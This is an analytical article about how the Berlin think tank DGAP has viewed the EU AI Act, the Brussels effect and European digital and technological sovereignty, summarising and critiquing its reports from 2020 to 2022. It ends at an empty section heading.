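# DGAP on the EU AI Act and European digital sovereignty

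## DGAP, the AI Act and the terms of the debate

The German Council on Foreign Relations (Deutsche Gesellschaft für Auswärtige Politik, DGAP) is a foreign-policy think tank in Berlin. Since 2020 its researchers have written about Europe's dependence on foreign technology and about the European Union's technology rules, including the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. They repeatedly argue that Europe's rules have influence abroad only while its market stays attractive and it can build its own technology. This argument draws on the Brussels effect, a theory from legal scholarship, and on the looser political terms "digital sovereignty" and "technological sovereignty".

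### The think tank

DGAP was founded on 29 March 1955 at the University of Bonn, where Chancellor Konrad Adenauer spoke at the event. According to DGAP's own history, 53 companies joined a sponsors' association to fund it. It was modelled on Chatham House in London and the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. DGAP had 2,975 members at the end of May 2026, and its experts produced 197 specialist publications in 2025, according to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025/2026* (2026).

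DGAP's income in 2025 was about €8.6 million. According to its *Finanzbericht* (2026), project grants supplied 37 percent of that, while the sponsors' association and an institutional grant from Germany's Foreign Office supplied about 24 percent each. Members' dues came to €416,000. The Foreign Office also pays for some projects, including one on norms in cyberspace. The lobby register of the Bundestag (2026), Germany's parliament, puts the ministry's total for the year at just under €2.4 million, or roughly 28 percent of DGAP's income. DGAP declared in the same register that it was not currently seeking to change any specific law.

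Technology companies with stakes on different sides of the sovereignty debate give money too. DGAP lists Meta in the band from €25,000 to €99,999, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle in lower ones. It also lists SAP, Deutsche Telekom and, in the band up to €250,000, Helsing, a German maker of military AI. Even €99,999 from Meta would be little more than 1 percent of DGAP's annual income. DGAP argues that the breadth of its funding ensures its independence. That is plausible for any single company but less so for the Foreign Office. The donor list does not link donors to particular publications.

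DGAP gave technology its own programme on 5 October 2020, when Tyson Barker, a former adviser in the US State Department, took charge of the new Technology and Global Affairs Program. Its subjects included data policy, internet governance, disinformation and cybersecurity (DGAP 2020). In the programme's mission statement, DGAP set out to help make Europe "fit for leadership" in AI, cloud computing, robotics and quantum computing, and to support the people writing global technology rules based on European values. The first of the programme's four guiding questions was how Europe could succeed in its "quest for digital sovereignty". Barker's collaborators included David Hagebölling, who was a research fellow from May 2021 to June 2022 and also worked at the Hasso Plattner Institute, a computer science institute. The programme produced a report by Barker and Hagebölling (2022).

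The work later moved to a larger unit, the Center for Geopolitics, Geoeconomics and Technology, under Claudia Schmucker, and its vocabulary changed noticeably. The questions on the web page of DGAP's *Center for Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Technology* concern competition with China and the United States, how to control dependencies and how to "build leverage over others". Leadership is now a matter of how Germany and Europe might "become shapers themselves". Other teams also touch on the subject, including the centre for Eastern Europe, which works on digital sovereignty and on the norms that authoritarian states set. DGAP planned to open a further centre, on geopolitics and technology, in the summer of 2026. It was still setting that centre up when it announced a change of leadership, according to diplo.news' *The German Council on Foreign Relations Will Be Led by a Co-Leadership* (2026).

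Publications under DGAP's name differ in standing. DGAP publishes its research as short memos, policy briefs, analyses and long reports, and its staff also write for other publishers. DGAP also owns a magazine published every two months, *Internationale Politik* (IP), and its English-language digital counterpart, *Internationale Politik Quarterly* (IPQ). Both publish DGAP's own authors alongside outside authors, some of whom disagree with them. An article in IP or IPQ is therefore evidence of what its author thinks, and DGAP's research reports also express the views of the people who signed them.

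### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as well as foreign providers if people in the EU use their systems' output. The Act takes a risk-based approach, in which duties depend mainly on how dangerous a use is and much less on the technique behind it.

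The Act bans some uses of AI outright, including social scoring. An authority or company may not use AI to rate people over time on their behaviour or character and then treat them worse in an unrelated setting or more harshly than their behaviour warrants. The fine for a violation can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

High-risk uses remain legal but carry most of the paperwork. The provider of software that ranks job applicants, for example, must run a risk-management process, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging, and design the system so that a human can oversee and override it. Before selling the product, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a procedure that EU law has long required for goods such as medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component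 of, a product that already needs an outside safety check, or if it serves a purpose listed in the Act, in areas such as employment, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. A listed system is exempt if it does only a narrow preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but never if it profiles individuals. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed the high-risk duties.

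Transparency duties apply to some other uses. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot has to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and someone who publishes a deepfake has to disclose that it is artificial. These duties can apply alongside the high-risk ones, as they would for a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is subject to no special duties of this kind, though other law, such as data protection, still applies.

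It is hard to classify AI by use when a model has no particular use. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate chapter for such models, and legislators added one after ChatGPT appeared. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many other products. A chatbot or hiring tool that runs on such a model is a system. If a Spanish firm builds a hiring tool on an American model, the American developer is responsible for the model and the Spanish firm for the tool.

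Every provider of a general-purpose model must

- keep technical documentation for the authorities,
- give companies that build on the model the information they need,
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law,
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the documentation and information duties. They lose the exemption if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, a danger that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm, for instance to public health, public security or fundamental rights. Providers of such models must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and tampering, and evaluate it, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses. The rules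 for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). For the type of network behind chatbots, this figure is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would use about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it. The provider would then have two weeks to notify the Commission and could argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of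 its capabilities or number of users. Both exceptions are needed because computation is only a rough measure of capability, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

### How European rules travel

The AI Act's reach over foreign companies is a matter of jurisdiction. An American developer that follows the Act for its customers in Lyon is obeying the law where it does business. The Brussels effect occurs when the developer also gives its customers in Ohio the same product, although no law there requires it.

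Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article of that name and developed the theory in a 2020 book with the same title. She argues that the EU can set standards for the world without negotiating with anyone, because it regulates its own market and companies then apply its rules elsewhere. She sets five conditions for this to happen.

The EU's market has to be large enough that foreign companies lose more by leaving it than by adapting to it. The EU also needs regulatory capacity, which means the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish violations. It must want strict rules, since a company that meets the strictest standard usually satisfies the laxer ones as well. The target of the rules has to be inelastic, meaning it cannot move away. Bradford therefore expects the effect more in food safety or privacy, where the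 rules cover consumers who stay in the EU, than in the taxation of financial trades, where capital can leave. Production also has to be non-divisible, meaning the company finds it legally, technically or economically impractical to make one version for Europe and another for everyone else. Mergers are legally non-divisible, for example, because two global firms cannot merge in Texas and stay separate in Belgium.

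A company stays in Europe if its revenue there exceeds the cost of complying, and it applies the European standard worldwide if running two versions costs more than using the strict one everywhere. Bradford calls this worldwide adoption the de facto Brussels effect. The de jure effect occurs when governments adopt EU-style rules in their own law. In her original account, the de facto effect leads to the de jure effect, because exporters that already pay to comply with EU rules have a reason to lobby for the same rules at home, so that domestic rivals bear the cost too.

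The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, spread by both routes. It gives people rights to see, correct, delete and move their personal data, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Conditions looked favourable because the market was large and rich, the rules were strict, the authorities could fine companies, and a company could not move its European users elsewhere. In May 2018, Microsoft announced that it would extend the core GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide, a pure case of the de facto effect.

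Other companies were able to divide their business. Reuters reported in April 2018 that Facebook was changing its terms so that some 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would no longer have a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which took them out of the GDPR's direct reach. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, regional American newspapers for which the European market was small, blocked European readers for a time. Predicting what a rule will do abroad therefore requires checking whether Bradford's conditions hold for each company, and sometimes for each product.

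On the de jure side, Brazil passed a general data protection law in August 2018 that resembles the GDPR in its legal grounds for using data, its individual rights and its reach over foreign companies. The fines are much lower, at 2 percent of a company's revenue in Brazil with a cap of 50 million reais per violation. It is hard to tell how much of this the GDPR caused, because Brazil's justice ministry had published a draft for public comment as early as 2010. Japan's case involves an exchange with the EU rather than corporate lobbying. The GDPR lets the Commission declare that a foreign country protects data adequately, after which companies may send personal data there without further safeguards. Japan obtained such a decision in January 2019, partly by adding stricter rules that apply only to data arriving from Europe.

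### Sovereignty, digital and technological

Digital sovereignty means, roughly, the ability of a state, the EU or a person to make their own choices about digital technology. Technological sovereignty is a closely related but more industrial idea, the ability to develop key technologies, make them, or obtain them securely from others. DGAP uses both terms. Its early programme aimed to study digital sovereignty, while its current research, according to its *Technology* web page, aims to support Europe's "technological sovereignty" and reduce dependencies.

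Neither term has a settled meaning. Pablo Wey and Arthur Laudrain of ETH Zurich, in the Center for Security Studies' *Unpacking European Digital Sovereignty* (2026), call digital sovereignty "a highly ambiguous concept" and advise policymakers to separate its normative, economic and geopolitical dimensions. For example, suppose a German city stores its files with an American cloud company in a Frankfurt data centre. European privacy law applies to those files, so the arrangement may be acceptable on normative grounds. Economically, it sends revenue to an American firm and does little for European suppliers. Geopolitically, it is riskier still, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows American authorities to demand data from American providers even when the servers are abroad, and the US government might one day restrict the service.

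The remedy depends on the concern. Someone worried about privacy will ask for better enforcement or encryption, someone worried about industry for subsidies or public contracts, and someone worried about coercion for a second supplier, who need not be European. These remedies can conflict. For example, a rule that reserves public contracts for European firms may help the industry but leave the city with a worse service. The word "sovereignty" lets politicians who want quite different things, including those in the German and French governments, support the same slogan.

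Europe's dependence is easier to establish. The University of Bonn's *Europe’s Digital Dependence Is Rising* (2026) measures reliance on foreign digital technology with an index. Between 2010 and 2023 the EU's score rose by half a percentage point, while China's fell by nearly 11 points and that of the United States by 6. The EU's rise is close to no change over thirteen years, so the contrast with the other two powers is more informative. European countries depend almost entirely on foreign providers for digital platforms. The university produced the study with the Vodafone Institute, whose parent company has a commercial interest in European digital policy. The data end in 2023, too early to capture most of the spread of general-purpose AI.

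None of Bradford's five conditions requires Europe to have its own technology companies. They describe a rich market with a competent regulator, and on a strict reading, a foreign supplier has more reason to follow European rules the more it earns in Europe. The supplier would lose by leaving, but Europe would also lose if it had no substitute for a product that the supplier withdrew or held back, and the supplier knows this. DGAP's central question is whether a region that makes rules but buys its technology abroad can keep its influence.

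## 2020–2021: can Europe lead by regulation alone?

DGAP published three reports on this question between April 2020 and November 2021, as the European Commission drafted the AI Act and EU governments began to negotiate it. None of the authors believed that rules would be enough. Barker (2021), in *The Digital Technology Environment and Europe’s Capacity to Act*, also argued that regulating early had disadvantages that Europe was reluctant to assess. Other think tanks had similar doubts. Hobbs (2020), in *Europe’s Digital Sovereignty*, an essay collection from the European Council on Foreign Relations, had already warned that the EU could not keep relying on its regulatory power.

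### A workshop before the AI Act

In *Towards European Anticipatory Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, Kolliarakis and Hermann (2020) reported on a workshop that DGAP and the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities ran in Berlin in September 2019. They drew twelve proposals from the discussion among researchers, officials, standards bodies and technology organisations. They collected no data of their own and do not say how many participants backed each proposal.

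Anticipatory governance means judging what a technology might do to society before it has spread, and steering it early. The tools range from voluntary codes of conduct to binding law, with research funding, technical standards and certification in between. An agreed vocabulary for AI is useful from the outset because it helps different systems work together. Standards for applications should come later, once people are using them, because they can block innovation if set too soon.

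Kolliarakis and Hermann's main advice on binding law was to regulate what people do with AI, not AI as such. They said lawmakers should first check whether existing law, such as the ban on discrimination, already covers a problem, and then name the uses that Europe will not tolerate. They suggested battlefield AI, facial recognition and emotion recognition as candidates for a ban, or for a moratorium until proper safeguards exist, as in medical research. They worried that extra laws would burden small European firms most, since large American companies can comply more easily. They also reported that companies were moving to the United States or China to develop AI and then selling the products in the EU.

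The Commission's draft AI Act took a similar approach a year later, with duties that depended on how AI was used, a short list of bans, and technical standards to fill in the detail. This similarity doesn't show that the workshop influenced the draft, because the Commission had already proposed sorting AI by sector and use in a White Paper in February 2020, two months before the DGAP report. Barker traces that scheme to Germany's Data Ethics Commission. The final Act is also less strict than the workshop's red lines. It excludes military AI and bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

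Kolliarakis and Hermann hoped that strict standards could help Europe compete, because customers abroad might choose a "European brand of AI" backed by institutions and standards. They called it debatable whether Europe had to trade competitiveness against its values at all, and they wanted money for research, shared data infrastructure and European champions alongside the rules. But they opposed trying to catch up in markets Europe had already lost, for example by building its own search engine. Their argument for the brand is weak because their evidence that European standards appeal to outsiders is the GDPR's influence on foreign regulation, which doesn't show that foreign customers prefer European products.

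### What 126 experts thought

Sahin and Barker (2021), in *Europe's Capacity to Act in the Global Tech Race*, compared Europe with the United States and China in AI, cloud computing, semiconductors, 5G and quantum technology. Their report came out on 22 April, a day after the Commission published its draft AI Act. They reviewed the literature, looked at indicators such as patents, start-ups and market shares, interviewed people in the field and ran a survey. They invited more than 2,500 experts from government, industry, research and civil society, and 126 (about 5 percent) answered between 12 January and 5 February. Berlin and Brussels were heavily represented.

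Of those who answered, 76 percent thought the EU too dependent on outsiders in cloud computing and 68 percent in AI. Most saw this as dependence on the United States, which 93 percent named for cloud computing and 80 percent for AI. Half considered the EU a peer of the leading powers in AI, while 48 percent saw its position as a risk to manage. Asked who led the world in AI, 60 percent said the United States, 31 percent China and under 4 percent Europe, but 55 percent expected China to be ahead in 2030. On strategy, 54 percent wanted Europe to take an independent path between the two powers, 46 percent wanted it to move closer to the United States, and none wanted it to move closer to China.

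The respondents had more faith in Europe's market and rules than in its technology. When they rated the EU's tools of foreign technology policy on a five-point scale of effectiveness, about 68 percent gave access to the EU market one of the top two scores, and about 58 percent did so for global regulatory power. They rated leadership in new technologies as the least effective tool. This was a small group, and many worked in the two capitals where people write and lobby over European rules, so they may well overrate what rules can do. The survey is better evidence of what the policy world believed in early 2021 than of Europe's actual position.

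Sahin and Barker's figures show Europe doing better in AI research than in turning it into business. In the comparison they cite, Europe produced 14,776 AI papers, against 15,199 from China and 10,287 from the United States. Of top-tier AI researchers, 18 percent came from Europe originally, compared with 29 percent from China and 20 percent from the United States, but they add that North American companies had drawn top European talent across the Atlantic. Only two European companies, Siemens and Philips, were among the ten largest holders of AI patents. Europe, including Britain, had 22 percent of the world's AI start-ups in 2018, but only six EU firms made a list of the 100 most promising. European technology companies raised a record €29 billion in venture capital in 2019, while American ones raised €114 billion.

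Sahin and Barker gave data protection as another reason for the gap, alongside weak commercialisation and scarce capital. They wrote that the GDPR "severely" limits the data available to train AI in the EU, whereas Chinese developers can collect data on faces and people's movements with few restrictions. But the GDPR covers only personal data, and they saw Europe's strength in industrial AI, where much of the data comes from machines. The restriction should therefore hurt a maker of shopping or social apps far more than a maker of factory software. They proposed keeping the protection and working around it with large pools of anonymised public data and more use of AI by public authorities.

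They concluded that relying on regulation and market access "will fall short in the long term", and wrote that Europe's habit of regulating first puts extra burdens on its own companies. The survey only modestly supports this second claim. Respondents rated twelve obstacles, including the regulatory environment, but the one that stood out was Europe's late start against dominant foreign companies.

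Microsoft supported the report financially and sells the kind of service on which respondents thought Europe was most dependent. Some of the report's advice suits the company, such as keeping the innovation system open and avoiding a technological split between blocs. Interoperability rules to help smaller cloud providers, which the report also recommends, suit it less.

### Market power as the linchpin

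Barker's own report followed on 29 November 2021. It was part of a project on German foreign policy funded by the Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation, according to DGAP's *Ideenwerkstatt Deutsche Außenpolitik* page. He divides Europe's strength in digital technology into three powers. Regulatory power is the ability to set rules at home and shape them abroad. Innovation power is the ability to develop new technology and, more importantly in his view, to commercialize it. Market power is the ability to use access to the European market as an incentive for foreign companies to accept European rules, and to open up trade within that market so European companies can grow.

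Barker calls market power the linchpin because the other two depend on it. A rule made in Brussels binds a Californian company only because the company wants to sell to the EU's 448 million people. A start-up in Lisbon can grow to the size of its American rivals only if it can sell across the EU as easily as they sell across the United States. Weak innovation also undermines regulation, because when Europe's economy grows more slowly, its market becomes a smaller part of the world's and foreign companies have less reason to follow its rules.

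Barker's main evidence is Europe's share of the world economy, which he puts at 21.5 percent in 2010 and under 17.5 percent at the start of the 2020s. The American share rose from 23 to 25 percent. These figures show relative decline but not yet a loss of influence, and Barker names no company that had stopped following European rules because of it. In Bradford's theory, companies stay in Europe for the revenue they earn there, which can grow even while Europe's share of the world economy falls. The share matters more when a company decides whether to apply European rules everywhere. If Europe accounts for half of its sales, one strict version for all customers may be cheapest, but if Europe accounts for a tenth, a separate European version looks more attractive. On this reasoning, decline would first reduce how far European rules spread, while companies kept obeying them in Europe.

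### Three versions of 2030

Barker based his picture of the future on a three-day online workshop in November 2020, where DGAP staff and outside experts built three scenarios for Europe's digital technology in 2030.

The baseline scenario, "Coding 2020 into 2030", extends existing trends. American politics swings between populism and liberal internationalism, so the EU often acts on its own. It writes new rules on AI, cloud computing, industrial data and platforms, and other countries and companies still follow them. But innovation stagnates, and Europe ends up, in Barker's phrase, as "rule maker and tech taker". Governments treat more and more technology as a security matter, which fragments data flows and investment, and public aid to start-ups fails because of bureaucracy and cautious officials. Cars and household appliances become software products, so Europe's best industries have to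 compete with Tesla, Xiaomi and Haier in their own markets.

In the worst case, "Made in China 2030", Europe gradually comes to rely on Chinese technology instead of American, beginning with hardware, smartphones and apps. Terms of service lock in Chinese control of the infrastructure, which China uses to exert political pressure. In the best case, "A Strong Europe in a Stable World", Europe matches the United States and China in patents, venture capital, skilled workers and start-ups worth over a billion, and the three cooperate. Gaia-X, a Franco-German project for linking cloud services under common European standards, becomes a model for the world, as the GDPR did. Barker derives ten conditions from this scenario, only one of which is mainly about rules. They include a completed single market for digital services, secure supply chains, more investment and reliable alliances.

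The baseline scenario fits the argument about market power less well than it first appears to. By 2030, Europe has fallen behind in technology and lost income and freedom of choice, but it can still set global standards because its market is still large. Barker warns separately, outside the scenario, that this regulatory influence could fade slowly or break away suddenly.

*Building European Resilience and Capacity to Act* (Kirch, Dinkel and Parkes, 2021) retold the scenarios from the same workshops for a general audience, using two variables where the originals had five or six. In its version of the status quo, the world at first adopts Europe's data and AI standards. Policymakers in Brussels then get carried away and quarrel with Washington over who speaks for democratic values, and by 2030 the United States and China are making the rules together without Europe. In the original account,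 by contrast, Europe still makes the world's rules.

Participants in the scenario exercise choose factors that are both influential and uncertain, combine them into different futures, and work backwards from 2030 to explain how each could have come about. Kirch and colleagues say that the results are plausible but not necessarily probable, and that readers should not take them at face value. Barker nonetheless calls the baseline the most likely outcome, without giving a probability.

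A scenario workshop can trace how one event might lead to another and bring out assumptions that officials no longer notice. It also gives people something to check later, such as whether Europe's share of venture capital is rising. But it cannot measure causes. If participants assume that heavy regulation slows innovation, their scenarios will contain slow innovation, which reflects the assumption and is not evidence for it. Participants can also explore only what occurs to them. Barker's three scenarios, which predate ChatGPT by two years, include no general-purpose chatbots. When introducing a new set of scenarios, DGAP (2023) conceded that experts' separate specialisms seldom capture the wider context and that such reports are often filed away and forgotten.

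### From defining a problem to having an effect

Barker uses the scenarios to assess the EU's capacity to act at five stages of policymaking. He finds the EU good at diagnosing problems and announcing plans, but much weaker at turning those plans into results at home.

The EU defines problems well, up to a point, and the Commission openly acknowledges where Europe lags. But the EU is bad at ranking its aims when they conflict, and it tends to overlook problems of its own making. Its institutions also disagree with each other. The Commission twice agreed terms with the United States for transferring personal data, and the European Court of Justice struck them down both times, in 2015 and 2020, because of American surveillance.

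The EU is flexible and ambitious in setting an agenda, partly because it chooses vague words. Its 2015 Digital Single Market strategy had specific aims, such as easier parcel delivery and an end to blocking customers by country. "Digital sovereignty", which replaced it, has no such defined aims, and Barker notes that its vagueness lets France and Germany put off a disagreement over industrial policy.

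Making policy is harder, because power in the EU is dispersed and no strong executive can settle disputes. At least seven Commission departments lead on some part of technology policy. Germany has the same problem on a smaller scale. When it debated which companies could supply its 5G networks, the defence, foreign and interior ministries disagreed with the economics ministry, the Chancellery and the federal cybersecurity office.

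On implementation, Barker criticised slow and uneven enforcement. The EU took ten years to abolish roaming charges. Most large technology companies chose Ireland as their base, which put them under the Irish data protection authority. It issued its first GDPR fine against one of them, €450,000 for Twitter, in December 2020, more than two years after the law took effect. Where the EU can only coordinate, national policies differ. It agreed common guidance on the security of 5G networks, but national rules on suppliers such as Huawei still varied, and eight member states had no system for screening foreign investment. The Commission responded by taking on more enforcement itself, which Barker expected the larger states to resist.

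He divides the last stage, impact, into effects at home and effects abroad. At home, the EU rarely checks whether its policies worked. The Commission predicted that the Digital Single Market would add €250 billion in growth but never checked whether it did. Some newer targets were too easy to be informative. The EU planned to double its number of unicorns (start-ups worth more than €1 billion) between 2021 and 2030, although the number had grown from 10 to over 53 in the previous decade.

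Barker considers the EU the world's most important regulator of digital technology. Global companies had made the GDPR their common standard, yet the EU had formally recognised only a few countries' data laws as equivalent to its own. He infers that EU rules spread abroad more because companies want to sell in Europe than because the EU can persuade governments. This supports his emphasis on the market, but it also means that the EU's influence depends on business decisions that companies can revise.

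### The price of regulating first

Barker's most disputable claim is that regulation has set Europe back. He says early rules contributed to a shortage of data which, along with other causes, made Europe miss the first wave of internet companies. In his account, the GDPR made conditions harder for technology start-ups, and limits on data then slowed the development of algorithms, at least for consumer products. He even suggests that the GDPR prevented data analysis that could have sped up the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines.

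Barker offers little evidence for these claims. He gives no figures on start-ups before and after the GDPR, and for the point about vaccines he cites a trade-magazine article from October 2020, before vaccination had begun in the EU. The GDPR also cannot explain why Europe produced no equivalent of Amazon, Google or Facebook, which were all established giants by the time it took effect in May 2018. Earlier European data protection law, which goes back decades, might be part of the explanation, but Barker does not make that case in any detail.

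He also names other causes: fragmented markets, scarce capital, caution about risk, and difficulty turning research into products. He does not estimate how much each of these, or regulation, contributes to the gap, but his own material suggests that the other causes are large. In the figures he published with Sahin, American technology firms raised about four times as much venture capital as European ones. Online retail in Europe is split among national companies such as Otto in Germany, Allegro in Poland and Bol.com in the Netherlands, partly because languages, tastes and tax systems differ, and relaxing the GDPR would not change that. A common rulebook can even reduce fragmentation, since a company then faces one law where it might have faced 27. Isolating the effect of the GDPR would require comparing similar firms before and after 2018, both in businesses that depend on personal data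 and in businesses that do not.

If enforcement was as weak as Barker describes, and the largest American companies could pick a lenient regulator and wait two years for a modest fine, the GDPR did little in that period to restrain the firms with the most data. Small European companies had the same duties, but fewer lawyers and no realistic choice of regulator. The GDPR may therefore have handicapped European firms against American ones more than its text would suggest, though this inference would also need testing.

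Barker is more convincing when he says that laws lag behind products. The GDPR took six years from first draft to application, and by 2021 facial recognition and automated decision-making had already advanced beyond parts of it. Work on the proposals that became the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two major laws on online platforms, had begun as early as 2013, and legislators were still negotiating them. The AI Act soon became another example, as its chapter on general-purpose models was added late. Barker conflates this complaint with the one about regulating first, but the EU can act before other governments and still lag behind the technology. If its mistake is acting before its competitors, perhaps it should wait. But waiting would make things worse if the mistake is taking six years, in which case the EU needs laws that it can amend quickly.

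Barker wants the EU to examine its failures openly, including state-backed projects such as Andromède, a French sovereign cloud that cost more than €200 million before it closed. He also wants it to monitor the impact of new laws as they take effect, but he does not call for repealing the GDPR or abandoning the AI Act. He argues that public money should go to fields where Europe is already strong, such as sensors, robotics and industrial machinery. He doubts that Europe could build up its own companies by closing off its market, and recommends alliances with other democracies, above all the United States.

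## 2022–2023: which kind of digital sovereignty?

Barker complained in 2021 that the vagueness of "digital sovereignty" let France and Germany put off a disagreement. In *A German Digital Grand Strategy*, Barker and Hagebölling (2022) distinguished two meanings of the term and urged the German government to commit to one of them.

Their report took about a year. DGAP invited 38 people, including politicians, senior officials, company managers, academics and digital-rights advocates, to seven off-the-record workshops between July and October 2021. Germany held a federal election that September, and some members were party staff who worked on election platforms and coalition agreements. Barker and Hagebölling occasionally consulted the group while writing. They do not record who supported which of their 48 recommendations. These range from appointing a technology ambassador to spending 2 percent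 of the army's new €100 billion fund on experimental defence technology. The Open Society Initiative for Europe, a philanthropic funder, paid for the project.

Much of their diagnosis concerns slow implementation. Germany ranked 20th of the 27 EU countries in adopting cloud computing, and by mid-2021 the federal government had paid out only €250 million of the €5 billion it had promised for AI. In 2021 Barker had blamed the GDPR for holding back European technology, but he and Hagebölling now called studies of its effect on innovation inconclusive and said the regulation sometimes created new opportunities.

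### Rules or players

The rules-centric idea of sovereignty comes from ordoliberalism, a German school of economics in which the state writes and enforces the rules of competition but does not choose which companies succeed. On this view, a country is sovereign if its people, companies and authorities can choose freely among suppliers and switch when they want to. The state protects that freedom by acting against cartels, requiring products to work together and enforcing rights such as privacy. Foreign companies are welcome if they comply. Angela Merkel, then chancellor, told the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2019 that digital sovereignty did not mean protectionism. In 2021, the leaders of Denmark, Estonia and Finland joined her in a letter on the subject.

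The player-centric idea puts more weight on who the suppliers are. Barker and Hagebölling attribute it to France and parts of the European Commission, and compare it to import substitution, the policy of using protective barriers to replace foreign goods with domestic ones. It favours support for European companies and rules that keep data in Europe. Both camps want a single digital market, more innovation at home and fewer weaknesses that outsiders could exploit, so they can sign the same declarations.

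Germany disagrees with France and the Commission over mobile networks, for example. Germany supports Open RAN, a set of common standards that would let a phone company combine equipment from different makers. This suits the rules-centric view, because more suppliers can compete and none can lock its customers in. France and the Commission worry about how Open RAN would affect Nokia and Ericsson, Europe's two large makers of 5G equipment.

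Barker and Hagebölling accept that ambiguity about the meaning of digital sovereignty once helped governments reach consensus. But by 2022 the EU was writing rules and funding projects for AI, cloud computing, chips and quantum technology, and officials had to decide in each case whether foreign companies could take part. Leaving the term undefined only delayed those decisions. They wanted Germany to publicly back the rules-centric version, built around freedom to choose, open markets and human rights.

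Their own advice does not fit entirely under one label. They want public purchasing to help a secure European cloud grow, and a state-backed fund to invest in strategically important start-ups. Germany planned to give about €6.8 billion towards a chip factory in Magdeburg for the American company Intel, so it was willing to support a foreign company as long as the factory was in Germany. The two labels are more accurate for positions on a particular question, such as whether a supplier's nationality should count against it, than for whole governments.

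### Who may store Europe's data?

Germany departed from its own tradition on cloud computing. The EU was drafting a certification scheme, the EUCS, to show customers how secure a cloud service is. Under an ordinary security standard, an American provider could earn the top grade by encrypting data well, controlling access and passing audits. France already had a stricter national scheme, SecNumCloud, meant to keep non-European providers out of public administration, and wanted similar "sovereignty requirements" in the EUCS. Germany, Italy and Spain backed France, while the Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland opposed the requirements.

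According to Barker and Hagebölling, the requirements effectively required data to stay in Europe and could shut Amazon, Microsoft and Google out of the top grade. The rules could also exclude European companies that operate in the United States, such as Deutsche Telekom, SAP and Bertelsmann. The certificates were voluntary, but Barker and Hagebölling expected governments to demand them in some form for public services, including schools and health care. Germany had taken a more open approach in Gaia-X, the Franco-German cloud project, which let American and Chinese companies take part in its governance. This disappointed some of the French participants, and several European companies started a rival alliance.

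France's position is easier to defend than the term "player-centric" suggests. An American provider has to answer demands for data under the CLOUD Act, however good its security. A rule about which country's law providers are subject to would address this problem directly, and the EU could still publish it and apply it to everyone. It would also explain why a German company with a large American business might fail the test. The drawback, as Barker and Hagebölling point out, is a smaller choice of services.

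As a compromise, SAP and Deutsche Telekom's IT subsidiary, T-Systems, formed partnerships with American providers to offer the providers' technology in Germany while limiting the legal grounds and technical means for foreign access to data. This could protect the data, but the German partner would still depend on the American company for the technology.

### The case against a third way

European politicians sometimes present their digital policy as a "third way" between a libertarian American model and an authoritarian Chinese one. Barker and Hagebölling reject this, and their argument runs in steps:

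1. A policy of standing apart from both powers strengthens the case for keeping data, online services and strategic technologies inside Europe.
2. Such a policy lends legitimacy to Russia and China, which also use the language of sovereignty when they claim control over their part of the internet.
3. Other countries do the same. Officials in India were already talking about a "fourth way".
4. The world splits into regional blocs that can keep out European companies and European rules.
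5. Europe does worse than before, because it relies on American digital services and East Asian hardware and has not yet built its own replacements.

European users and manufacturers would meanwhile lose access to technology. Barker and Hagebölling conclude that Germany cannot place itself at an equal distance from Washington and Beijing.

They propose a democratic technology order with the EU and the United States at its core. Together they accounted for 42 percent of the world economy and 41 percent of world trade, so companies would find a joint standard much harder to ignore than a European one. This would partly make up for the shrinking European market that had worried Barker in 2021. The main forum would be the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which was already discussing export controls, investment screening and the supply of chips. They also imagine a wider "trust zone" of democracies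 that would regulate flows of skills, capital and data, and whose members would keep cooperating because they depend on one another. Other partners they have in mind include Japan, South Korea and Britain.

The first step of the argument is the most doubtful. Europe can write rules that differ from those of both powers and still let foreign companies compete under them. The GDPR did roughly that, and so would Barker and Hagebölling's own rules-centric doctrine. Their objection is strong against a third way that closes the market, but weak against one that consists of distinctive law. More than half of the experts Sahin and Barker surveyed in 2021 wanted an independent European path, but they could choose that answer without wanting data kept in Europe.

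In their proposal, Barker and Hagebölling also assume that the United States would cooperate. This was reasonable in November 2022, when the Trade and Technology Council had gained importance after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They mention that memories of the 2013 American surveillance scandal and Donald Trump's election in 2016 still overshadowed the German debate. But the "stabilizers" they recommend are meant to protect German industry from the rivalry between the United States and China, not from American pressure on Europe.

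Barker did know that Washington could use technology as leverage, and wrote in *The Impact of Technological Developments on Foreign Policy*, a position paper for the Dutch parliament, that the United States increasingly exploited the world's dependence on American technology as it confronted China. Mutual dependence stabilizes relations between friendly governments, but it also gives an unfriendly government something to threaten with. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and a third option re-entered the debate that year as the "European Way".

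### How German ideas become European rules

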